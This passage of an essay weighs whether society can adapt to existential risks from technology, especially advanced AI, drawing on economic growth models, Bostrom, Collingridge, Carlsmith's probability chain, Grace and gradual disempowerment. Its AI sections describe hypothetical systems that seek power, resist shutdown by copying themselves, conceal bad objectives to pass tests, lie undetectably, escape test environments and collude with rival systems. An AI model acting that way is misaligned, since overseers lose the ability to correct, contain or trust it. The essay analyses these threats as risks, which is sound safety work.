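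Survival depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls fast enough to leave some chance that the catastrophe never happens. If γ is 1 or less, the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, even under the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the first case with a simulation in which γ = 1.5. It starts in about 1949, and the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today and rises for roughly another 25 years before it starts to fall. In this simulation, the probability of long-run survival from today is about 65 per cent.

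That leaves a 35 per cent chance of existential catastrophe in a society that does everything the planner recommends. The risk accumulated over the 25 years before the peak is only about 3 per cent. Nearly all the rest comes afterwards, because the hazard eventually falls by only about 0.4 per cent a year. The risk is therefore not small, even though the model assumes that society will respond.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if dangerous technologies already exist, stagnation leaves people exposed to them indefinitely, while faster growth lets people afford safety sooner. In their simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They note that this result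 concerns technology as a whole and does not count against regulating risky uses, since early and severe regulation is one of the main benefits of growth in the model. They also say that the effect of acceleration is ambiguous when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it.

In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's original model made consumption the source of existential risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. The 2024 version addresses this by putting technology directly into the hazard function. But it still assumes that β is larger than α, so that safety spending can always outpace the danger, and nobody has measured either number for engineered viruses or advanced AI.

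The other large assumption is that a single planner makes the decisions. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that the hazard falls only if people can buy the safety they want, which a lack of coordination could prevent. A race between companies could plausibly prevent it too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each competing firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but may raise or lower the risk of disaster depending on market structure.

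Some evidence suggests that richer societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites health's growing share of spending and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. The health figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a patient who pays for treatment gets most of the benefit. A lower risk of extinction benefits everybody, so each person tends to invest too little in it, as with resilience.

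### How much to spend, and when it is too late

In slides from November 2025, the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers an AI that brings very fast growth but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone (Jones 2025). The risk people would accept depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. With γ = 1, they would accept a 33 per cent risk. With γ at 2 or 3, they would accept 2 per cent or less. But if the same AI also halved death rates, even people with γ = 3 would accept a risk of about 25 per cent. This is because the calculation assumes that individuals are selfish and care only about their own total risk of death, not its cause.

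In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the arrival of AI for granted and assumes a one-time 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With a life valued at about $10 million, the figure American agencies use, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. This calculation ignores future generations. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, though Jones admits that the analogy is limited.

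In this model, the best amount to spend would be zero if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or if the money were a fifth as effective. Jones ran ten million simulations, drawing the uncertain figures at random from wide ranges. The average best amount was 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. Actual spending is far below that average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, while 1 per cent of American GDP is close to $300 billion. They think Ord's figure is probably a great underestimate, partly because it leaves out consumption lost to regulation, but it would have to be thousands of times too low to close the gap.

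Spending also does less to reduce risk when time is short. When Jones cuts the time before the risk is realised from ten years to five, optimal spending rises to 16.9 per cent of GDP a year, yet the remaining risk is 0.78 per cent instead of 0.67 per cent.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates when safety work would come too late. He models an AI company whose regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed a fixed monthly ceiling and that the company will reach no milestone more than a year late, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake it. In his scenario, the final model's hazard without any safety research is about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research turns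 out to be less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

In general, safety spending comes too late when the time left is shorter than the number of halvings required multiplied by the time each one takes. Wealth helps only a little, because research has diminishing returns. In Gan's scenario, raising safety's share of computing power from 5 per cent to 100 per cent makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast. Doing safety research first helps more. A company that spends a year on it before resuming development can then move as fast as before, because its supply of chips has grown during that year. This policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe even if safety research is only about 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. Developing at full speed leaves a 75 per cent chance with the assumed productivity. These figures depend on judgments that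 Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, and he notes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In all these models, adaptation reduces the hazard if a society spends enough on it early enough. Some inventions might be too dangerous for any ordinary amount of adaptation to be enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than care.

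His main example is a counterfactual in which anyone could make an atomic bomb from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only states have been able to produce. In the counterfactual, the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing. But he could persuade them only by explaining why, and the explanation would spread the secret, so in the event tree the warning would itself add to the hazard. People would evade a ban on physics research, and other countries would find the method anyway.

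Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make from common materials. Even in his optimistic scenario, after several cities are destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries, execute people who keep them, and search private homes. People abandon the cities and live without electricity. This society has adapted, which shows that adaptation does not guarantee a good outcome.

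Ordinary adaptation would fail against easy nukes because everyone's safety would depend on the few people most willing to use them. If ten million people could build such a weapon and one in a million of them tried each year, there would be ten attempts a year. Even a police force that stopped 99 per cent of them would let one through every ten years on average.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as destruction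 at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply doom, because a defence may appear later and end the period of danger. But he argues that to be safe against every possible black ball, the world would need real-time surveillance of everybody, and in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention does. More limited measures would protect against particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of everyone owning a machine that makes it. These measures restrict access at source, because protection against a black ball depends on stopping the capability from spreading.

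### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980 why people usually can't recognise a black ball in time to decide against drawing it. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is apparent, he argued, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes this to the way people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, while groups with an interest in its survival form around it and resist control just when the evidence would justify it.

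The dilemma exposes a weakness in the event tree, which treats the chance of a warning and the chance of a timely response as separate figures. As a technology spreads, the first rises and the second falls. Suppose that in a technology's first years the chance of a clear warning is 0.2 and the chance of a timely response is 0.9. Ten years later the evidence is plentiful and the chance of a warning is 0.95, but the technology has become hard to change and the chance of a timely response is 0.2. The chance of both is 0.18 in the early years and 0.19 later, so society is hardly better placed with abundant evidence than it was with almost none. The dilemma also implies that adapting to a technology can make it harder to control, because adaptation is part of what entrenches it.

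Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling stress in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he wanted societies to choose technologies that are easy to correct. He advised keeping several options open, not depending on any one of them, and preferring designs that tolerate mistakes, such as many small units rather than a few very large ones. If such choices kept the later chance of a timely response at 0.6, the product would be 0.57 instead of 0.19. He also thought people could use general knowledge of similar technologies to avoid big mistakes, even before they knew much about the one in question. Wildavsky's preference for resilience depends on the same ability to correct errors.

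For AI, this advice gives reasons both for and against releasing open models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour these models, which give societies more options, but nobody can correct a decision to release them.

### Objections and replies

Critics of quantified risk analysis often say that its numbers are invented. The probabilities in the event tree above are invented, and no analyst has much better ones for advanced AI. The choice of probabilities can greatly change the result. In Jones's model, letting the risk of extinction vary between 0 and 10 per cent instead of 0 and 2 per cent raises the average best amount of spending from 8.1 to 20.7 per cent of GDP.

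Aven (2010) explains that when a situation is unique, analysts interpret probabilities as subjective, because there are no similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. Kaplan and Garrick likewise treat a probability as a measure of a state of knowledge, and they calibrate it with a lottery. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing one of the first 632 tickets out of 1,000. When data are scarce, they write, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". They also claim that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same figure. Estimates for AI show no such agreement. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. He uses 75 per cent for a full-speed race. These figures cover different events and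 periods, but they still vary too much for any one of them to deserve much trust.

The better reply is that people who refuse to give numbers still rely on them. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, notes that a qualitative assessment generally yields only adjectives, such as a "small" risk. Risks of one in 500 and one in 50 million can both be called small, but in the example of the two harms they lead to opposite policies. Stating an estimate also lets other people find its errors. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the existential risk from power-seeking AI, for instance, is a chain of conditional probabilities, so critics have been able to dispute them one by one.

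A second complaint is that the list of scenarios is never complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study worried less about the accidents its engineers had listed than about those they had missed. Kaplan and Garrick made two replies to them. First, the same ignorance affects every alternative, including not building reactors, so it cannot by itself favour one of them. Second, analysts can add a category called "other" to the list and estimate its probability as they do for the listed scenarios. They always have one piece of evidence about it, which is that no such event has happened yet, or it would already be on the list.

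This works tolerably well for reactors, which have run for many years in large numbers, but badly for a new technology with a rare catastrophic failure. By a standard statistical rule, *n* years without an event show with 95 per cent confidence only that its rate is below about 3/*n* a year. Showing that the rare harm in the earlier example is less likely than one in 20,000 a year would therefore take about 60,000 years without an event. Ten such years with a new kind of AI system would be consistent with a rate as high as 0.3 a year. So the "other" category makes ignorance visible without reducing it, and where the worst outcome is extinction, that ignorance may account for most of the estimated risk.

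Analysts also tend to count what is easy to list. They can put figures on deaths and broken equipment more readily than on a gradual loss of trust in institutions. Genus and Stirling report that supporters of responsible innovation, a movement in research policy, doubt that risk-based methods give reliable early warnings, and prefer to explore several futures without predicting any of them. The bias can also lead analysts to underestimate adaptation, because an attacker's steps are easier to list than the improvised responses of thousands of people. This is one source of what Schubert called sleepwalk bias.

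The shape of a tree affects the estimate. If an analyst splits a response into three steps, each with a probability of 0.8, it succeeds 51 per cent of the time. If the analyst splits the same response into six such steps, the figure is 26 per cent. Leaving out a parallel line of defence also lowers the estimate. Two independent responses that would each stop 24 per cent of hazards would together stop 42 per cent. Sceptics of adaptation can therefore make it look feeble using only plausible numbers. The remedy is to estimate the whole response directly as well, and to look for the mistake when the two figures disagree.

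Finally, precaution can cause harms that an analysis of the technology alone leaves out. Surveillance of the kind Bostrom describes could make a tyranny permanent, and delay, as Andreessen argues, can cost lives. Kaplan and Garrick likewise hold that no risk is acceptable in isolation, but only as part of the best available mix of costs, benefits and risks. An analyst should therefore draw a tree for the precaution too. In the example of the two harms, a precaution that costs 100 a year and halves the chance of the irreversible harm saves 1,000 a year if that chance is one in 500. If the chance is one in 50 million, the precaution saves only 0.01 a year, and its critics are right to call it a waste.

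## The case that advanced AI is different

Whether a precaution against irreversible harm is worth the money depends on how likely the harm is. People who regard advanced AI as a special danger think the harm is fairly likely, because they doubt that societies could learn from their mistakes with AI as they did with cars and reactors. Most accept that people coped with earlier technologies, but they reject the adaptation argument's other premises, that AI resembles those technologies and that its harms will be visible early, slow to develop and recoverable.

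*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the most careful accounts of how advanced AI differs from earlier technologies. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

The most familiar difference is speed. Companies can use AI to do AI research, so each generation of systems may help them build the next one sooner. If abilities rose from manageable to dangerous within months, researchers would have little time to study the first failures, and legislators would have even less time to respond. Carlsmith thinks a sudden jump would make matters worse, but his argument doesn't depend on one.

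AI systems can also act. A system that pursues objectives using a good model of the world could plan against people trying to contain it, which contamination from a reactor meltdown cannot do. Whatever its objective, it would usually achieve more if it had more money and computing power and nobody could turn it off, so it would have a reason to seek power. Brown and Duguid counted the off switch as the last resort against computer viruses. A virus cannot anticipate being switched off, but a capable planner could, and it could copy itself to other machines first.

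Some failures of advanced AI might be irreversible. When a bridge collapses, the damage is limited and engineers build the next one better. Planes became safe in a similar way, through many crashes. Carlsmith compares a power-seeking system to an engineered virus, which becomes harder to contain as it spreads. He argues that a laboratory storing a virus able to kill nearly everyone ought to withstand even a nuclear attack, and nobody builds bridges or planes to that standard.

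Finally, early AI systems may behave well only while they are too weak to get away with behaving badly. A plane flies the same whether or not it is being inspected, but a strategic AI system with a bad objective would have a reason to pass its tests. Carlsmith gives a crude example from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from replicating too fast, so he measured each mutant in a test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test. When he randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to replicate fast only some of the time, which let them evade deletion. Selection alone defeated the test, without any planning by the organisms.

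Concealment can make a good record worthless as evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a system has a dangerous objective, and that a safe system passes a test 95 per cent of the time. If a dangerous system passes 30 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 7 per cent. But if a dangerous system conceals its objective well enough to pass as often as a safe one, the chance stays at 20 per cent however many times the system passes.

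These arguments apply to AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith accepts that other AI systems may do a lot of harm, but finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain that harm before it became existential, since those systems would not resist being contained. By that reasoning, society has a fair chance of adapting to fraud or faulty medical software.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

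Carlsmith divides the worry into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
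|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
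| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 per cent. Most of the technical dispute is about the third premise. Developers train AI systems by selecting for behaviour they can measure, and they neither set the resulting objectives directly nor fully understand them. Carlsmith still gave this premise only a 40 per cent probability, partly because selecting hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent the problem. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the first two premises seem more likely to be true than they did in 2021. Treating both as certain raises the result to about 10 per cent.

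Carlsmith did not trust the exact figure. Low but plausible values for each premise gave about 1 per cent, and high ones gave about 40. To test whether using six premises had lowered the result, he tried a version with three, which gave 4.6 per cent. This is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, which he later corrected to about 4. He differed from Carlsmith mainly in being more optimistic about possible remedies.

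By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that advanced AI would destroy the entire future of the human species. This later figure has no 2070 deadline, so the two are not strictly comparable. He was about to join one of the companies building the technology, and he wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important role in such a catastrophe. His estimate is therefore hard to dismiss as an outsider's alarm, though he had warned in 2021 that most of the people he discussed the subject with were heavily selected for worrying about it.

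Surveys of larger groups give lower estimates. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. The newest estimates come from a survey in May and June, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It asked how likely AI was, by 2100, to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2 per cent if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical work. Either this catastrophe or the one Carlsmith describes could happen without the other, because people could lose control without dying, or die in huge numbers and recover.

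The forecasters disagreed about the size of the risk, but optimists and pessimists both said that faster progress increases it by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. Both groups therefore treat adaptation as possible but not automatic.

### Where warnings and corrections enter the chain

Carlsmith's estimate already includes a good deal of adaptation. He doubts the fourth premise partly because he expects "warning shots", in which weaker systems lie, break out of test environments or take resources without permission, and people catch them. He doubts the fifth because people may contain the damage even after a severe failure. If both premises were certain, his estimate would be about 20 per cent instead of 5. This reduction reflects the limits of the machines as well as society's responses, so crediting all of it to adaptation gives a generous *r* of about 0.74. The remaining risk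 is still 5 per cent.

He also gives examples of successful correction. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, fewer states have acquired nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and scientists have mostly left human cloning alone. These are good precedents for the claim that people respond, but like Brown and Duguid's example of genetically modified crops, they are closer to restricting a technology at its source than to adapting to it.

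Carlsmith gives several reasons why warnings may not be enough. A quick fix can hide a problem without solving it. If developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it to tell only the lies they would miss. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so warnings may become rarer as the danger grows, and people may mistake this for success. Even a warning that everyone understands may not stop everyone. A company that accepts the cost of safer methods loses ground to one that doesn't, which puts pressure on careful companies too. Carlsmith compares this with climate change, where emissions continued even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching consensus in the 1980s.

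Many experts expect AI to cause a disaster large enough to serve as a warning. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If one happened, they thought it as likely as not to come by 2035. But the forecasters mostly had cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure in mind. Engineers would learn about faulty software from a power cut it caused, and stricter rules might follow, but the power cut would reveal little about whether a well-behaved system was concealing its objectives.

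By 2025 Carlsmith had become more pessimistic about correction. He thought the best available plan for superintelligence was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the safety problem for people, in a field where nobody can learn by trial and error from the most important failures. He concluded that no company had an adequate plan.

### Gaps in the basic case

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, describes the usual argument that superhuman AI systems will have goals, that those goals will be bad, and that systems with bad goals will take control of the future. She thinks several steps of this argument are missing. For each gap, she describes what the world might look like if the gap were real, which gives readers something to check.

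Grace first doubts that advanced AI systems will have goals in the dangerous sense, which means consistently taking whatever action best serves the goal. Almost any resource in the universe would be useful to such a system. But a system can push towards an outcome in more limited ways. An ordinary thermostat does so very simply, a cleverer one might open and close the windows, and an extreme one might build a mining empire to pay for heating. Grace argues that buyers will want something well short of the extreme, since a system that pursues its goal too zealously causes trouble for its owner long before it threatens humanity. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. In her imagined world, an AI system works to make the supermarket chain Walmart profitable, and does it well, but never considers manipulating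 everybody's brains.

This is a strong point because it shows that commercial pressure favours some caution. It also suggests that the danger depends on how far along the scale developers go. They have gone further than in one of Grace's scenarios, where most demand is for systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. Grace also concedes that owners will accept more agency than is good for society, since other people bear some of the harm.

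Second, she doubts that the goals would be bad. People's values differ, and most people would not regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as a catastrophe. So an AI system whose values differ only slightly from its designers' might be no worse than a different human in charge. Grace also disputes the idea that human values are "fragile", meaning that leaving out one component ruins the whole. A face without a nose looks wrong too, but programs that learn to generate faces from many photographs don't leave out the nose, as a person listing facial features from memory might.

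The face example shows that a machine can learn a complicated human concept, but Carlsmith worries about what a system does with the concept. He expects capable systems to understand very well what people want, whether or not they are motivated to provide it. Grace acknowledges that if training can produce a system that only pretends to share its designers' goals, its real goals could be almost anything and are probably unacceptably far from human values. Her reassurance therefore depends on developers avoiding or detecting such pretence, and good test results cannot establish that they have.

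If Grace persuades a reader to halve the probability of the third premise, from 40 to 20 per cent, the combined probability is about 2.6 per cent, or one chance in 39. The gaps she identifies are good reasons to reject confident predictions of doom, but uncertainty about those steps does not make the risk small.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because they have always needed people to function, and that AI may remove that need. The argument does not depend on deceptive machines or a sudden leap in ability.

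People influence institutions explicitly, through votes, strikes and what they choose to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that needed a skilled workforce and a willing army had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this implicit influence matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

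The argument that advanced AI is different is clearest for wages. Like Mowshowitz, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that displaced workers could move to new jobs if AI can do nearly all intellectual work. When they wrote, labour had received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70 per cent. People without wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. Investment could shift towards whatever AI-run businesses buy from one another.

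AI could also make states depend less on their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less need for educated, contented citizens. Political scientists already describe "rentier states", which rely on oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their people. Even dictators have needed police and soldiers, who might refuse an order, and automated forces would remove that check. Harmful ideologies have likewise needed enough living, healthy followers to pass them on, but AI systems could spread an ideology without them.

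Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people noticed the problem and used one institution to correct another, they could end up moving it elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everybody an income, for example, that would repair household finances, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. The companies and officials who gained from automation would also have growing means to influence laws and opinion.

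This account is a problem for the adaptation argument because it concerns *r* itself. If people can respond to technology largely because institutions need them, a technology that ends that need also weakens their ability to respond. This could happen while life seemed to improve, with rising incomes, less crime and better public services, so warning signs might never appear, or might look like success. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics that would show the change earlier, such as AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

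Two cases complicate the comparison with oil states. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the money came. Retired people in rich countries do little paid work, yet governments protect their pensions because they vote. Both cases suggest that people can keep explicit influence, such as the vote, for a long time without being of much economic use. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and courts, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, so neither case shows what happens when a state needs hardly anyone.

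Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios leave out society. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, never feedback that slows the process down, and that their society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He thinks history makes this implausible. People act on what they believe about a situation, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. The expectation of very powerful AI might provoke mass movements, bans or political upheaval long before the technology arrived. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

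His objection resembles Schubert's complaint about sleepwalk bias, and it is a fair criticism of how the scenario is built. It is less fair to say that opposition is missing altogether, since Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and explain why they might fail. Jedlička also does not predict that opposition would succeed. Two of the mechanisms he lists could speed up disempowerment: lock-in, where early choices become hard to reverse, and people's emotional attachment to AI systems. He makes a strong case that society will respond, but he expects the response to include serious conflict, which hardly supports the conclusion that the risk is small.

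### Superintelligence, control and speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor reject many of these scenarios because they doubt that AI systems will ever be so much more capable than people. The most direct reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. It disputes their view of how quickly AI will spread and their reasons for thinking that AI will remain manageable.

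One dispute is about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence has no single scale and that analysts should instead consider power, the ability to change one's environment. They think people already perform close to the limit on many tasks where chance restricts how well anyone can do. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project answers that size has no single scale either, yet a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. It adds that the supposed human limit keeps moving, since researchers found individual "superforecasters" who beat earlier experts, then found ways to combine forecasts that beat the individuals. It argues that it would be a coincidence if current human performance were exactly the best possible.

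The reply is a good answer to the claim that human ability sets a fixed ceiling, but it doesn't show how much further improvement is possible. The AI Futures Project admits that forecasting may already be near its limit. One sympathetic reader pointed out that its examples of human improvement, such as athletes and geniuses, mostly show shrinking gains, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The group's case for a large leap rests instead on AI improving AI, which it expected to begin within two to ten years.

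The AI Futures Project also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that learning from real life must be slow, which they illustrated with the long development of self-driving cars. It notes that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours, and concludes that self-driving cars took so long because the machines needed so much data. But those teenagers have already spent years learning to see, move and judge distances, so the comparison understates how much data people need too.

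The dispute about control matters more for adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on audits, monitoring, and giving each system only the access it needs. The AI Futures Project agrees that these help while AI is near human level, and values the extra time they would provide. But it thinks that facing a much more capable opponent is more like dealing with espionage. Strong passwords and spam filters can protect a company from ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency also has to worry that its own staff work for the enemy, so it cares about loyalty as well as access. The group argues that people will likewise need AI systems whose goals do not include defeating them, and that extra AI defenders would not help if they were misaligned too. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese systems built to oppose each other make a deal with each other.

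The comparison is apt, but intelligence agencies survive disloyal employees, partly by dividing up secrets so that no one person can betray everything. Their experience supports using layered control against opponents of roughly equal ability. The group's conclusion also assumes that AI systems will be far more capable than humans, so the argument about control mostly repeats the argument about superintelligence.

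The last dispute is about which risks deserve attention. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. For example, an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of striking Earth was a speculative risk until further measurements showed whether it would hit. Nuclear war, by contrast, is a real risk that more observation will not remove. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative and doubt that estimates of its probability should guide policy.

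The AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war are hardly more certain. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war by 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and a quarter at 40 per cent or more. The group also recalls early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about Covid. "Growthers" expected infections to keep growing along the same curve, while "base-raters" relied on the world usually changing slowly. The base-raters' rule is usually sound, but it failed then, when people needed a warning.

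One striking success doesn't show how often extrapolation works, and the group mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a counterexample. Its better argument is that Narayanan and Kapoor are inconsistent. They take the erosion of social trust by AI seriously, although nobody knows whether AI will erode trust or strengthen it, so uncertainty about whether a risk exists cannot be a sufficient reason to set it aside. However, Narayanan and Kapoor do not advise governments to do nothing, and the AI Futures Project counts them as "75% allies" because both sides support transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

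### Whether the claim escapes all evidence

In 2026, sceptics objected more broadly that "AI is different" can be used to dismiss any precedent. Proponents can answer evidence that past technologies spread slowly by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round the obstacles, and evidence that present systems are manageable by saying that future ones will not be. The sceptics argue that no observation can count against this position, because its defenders can always imagine a more capable system. They add that historians with full archives still disagree about the causes of past events, so nobody should trust a deduction about a system that doesn't exist.

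Some of the writing deserves this criticism. The AI Futures Project says it expects AI capable enough to make all calculations about what AI cannot do "moot", which would be grounds for dismissing even correct calculations. The argument from concealment carries the same risk, because a person who treats misbehaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of cunning learns nothing from either.

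Carlsmith's version is easier to test. He sets a date and a scale of damage, and says he would feel a lot less worried if one of his key premises turned out to be false. He also expects crude deception in weaker systems before skilled deception in stronger ones. If developers search hard for deception in systems that plan and understand their situation, and keep finding none, his estimate should fall. The test is imperfect, since he allows that the period of clumsy deception might be very short. With Grace's imagined worlds and the economic measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, people also know in advance what to look for.

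The adaptation argument can also be impossible to refute with evidence. Its defenders can count every averted disaster as a success and every harm as a lesson learned, and no society could record its own extinction as a counterexample. The difficulty of prediction does not favour them either, for the reason Kaplan and Garrick gave about unlisted reactor accidents. Both sides should state which feature of AI matters and what evidence would show whether it is present.

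### Technology and the end of earlier worlds

Another objection accepts that AI may end the human world but denies that this would make it unique. Its proponents argue that hunter-gatherers saw their tribe as the world, and that farming peoples destroyed many such worlds through war, slavery and displacement, yet life as a whole went on and mostly improved. They regard future AI systems as new members of the world, whose lives and achievements would matter too, and think that equating human extinction with the end of everything may one day seem as narrow as equating the world with one tribe. They also compare pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, because AI may come to drive most economic growth.

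The history is broadly right, but it weakens the adaptation argument. The bands that disappeared did not adapt, and the claim that society coped comes from the descendants of those who replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues use a milder example, in which many Indigenous cultures in North America are flourishing artistically, with modern tools and wider audiences, but have little power within the states that surround them. They suggest that partial disempowerment might be like this for everyone.

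So the objection disputes how bad the outcome would be, not the size of the risk. Carlsmith's sixth premise covers this question. He gave it 95 per cent, leaving some room for AI systems to build a good future. He doubts that intelligence by itself leads to good aims, since making a program that tries to lose at chess more intelligent would not make it try to win. He also thinks that sharing power with AI systems might ultimately be right, provided that people choose it knowingly. Someone much more hopeful, who gave the sixth premise 50 per cent, would still get 2.7 per cent after multiplying all six premises. People alive today could accept that AI minds matter and, like the hunter-gatherers, still have every reason to avoid dying in the transition.

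## What past technologies and past warnings show

People who argue that society will adapt most often defend the historical part of their argument, that people feared earlier technologies and society coped, usually with an example. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticized one such example. A social media thread had recounted how people once worried about coffee, pointed out that coffee is safe, and concluded that AI will be safe too. Alexander says he has repeatedly tried to find a version of this "coffeepocalypse" argument that works. In his view, it has the same form as arguing that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

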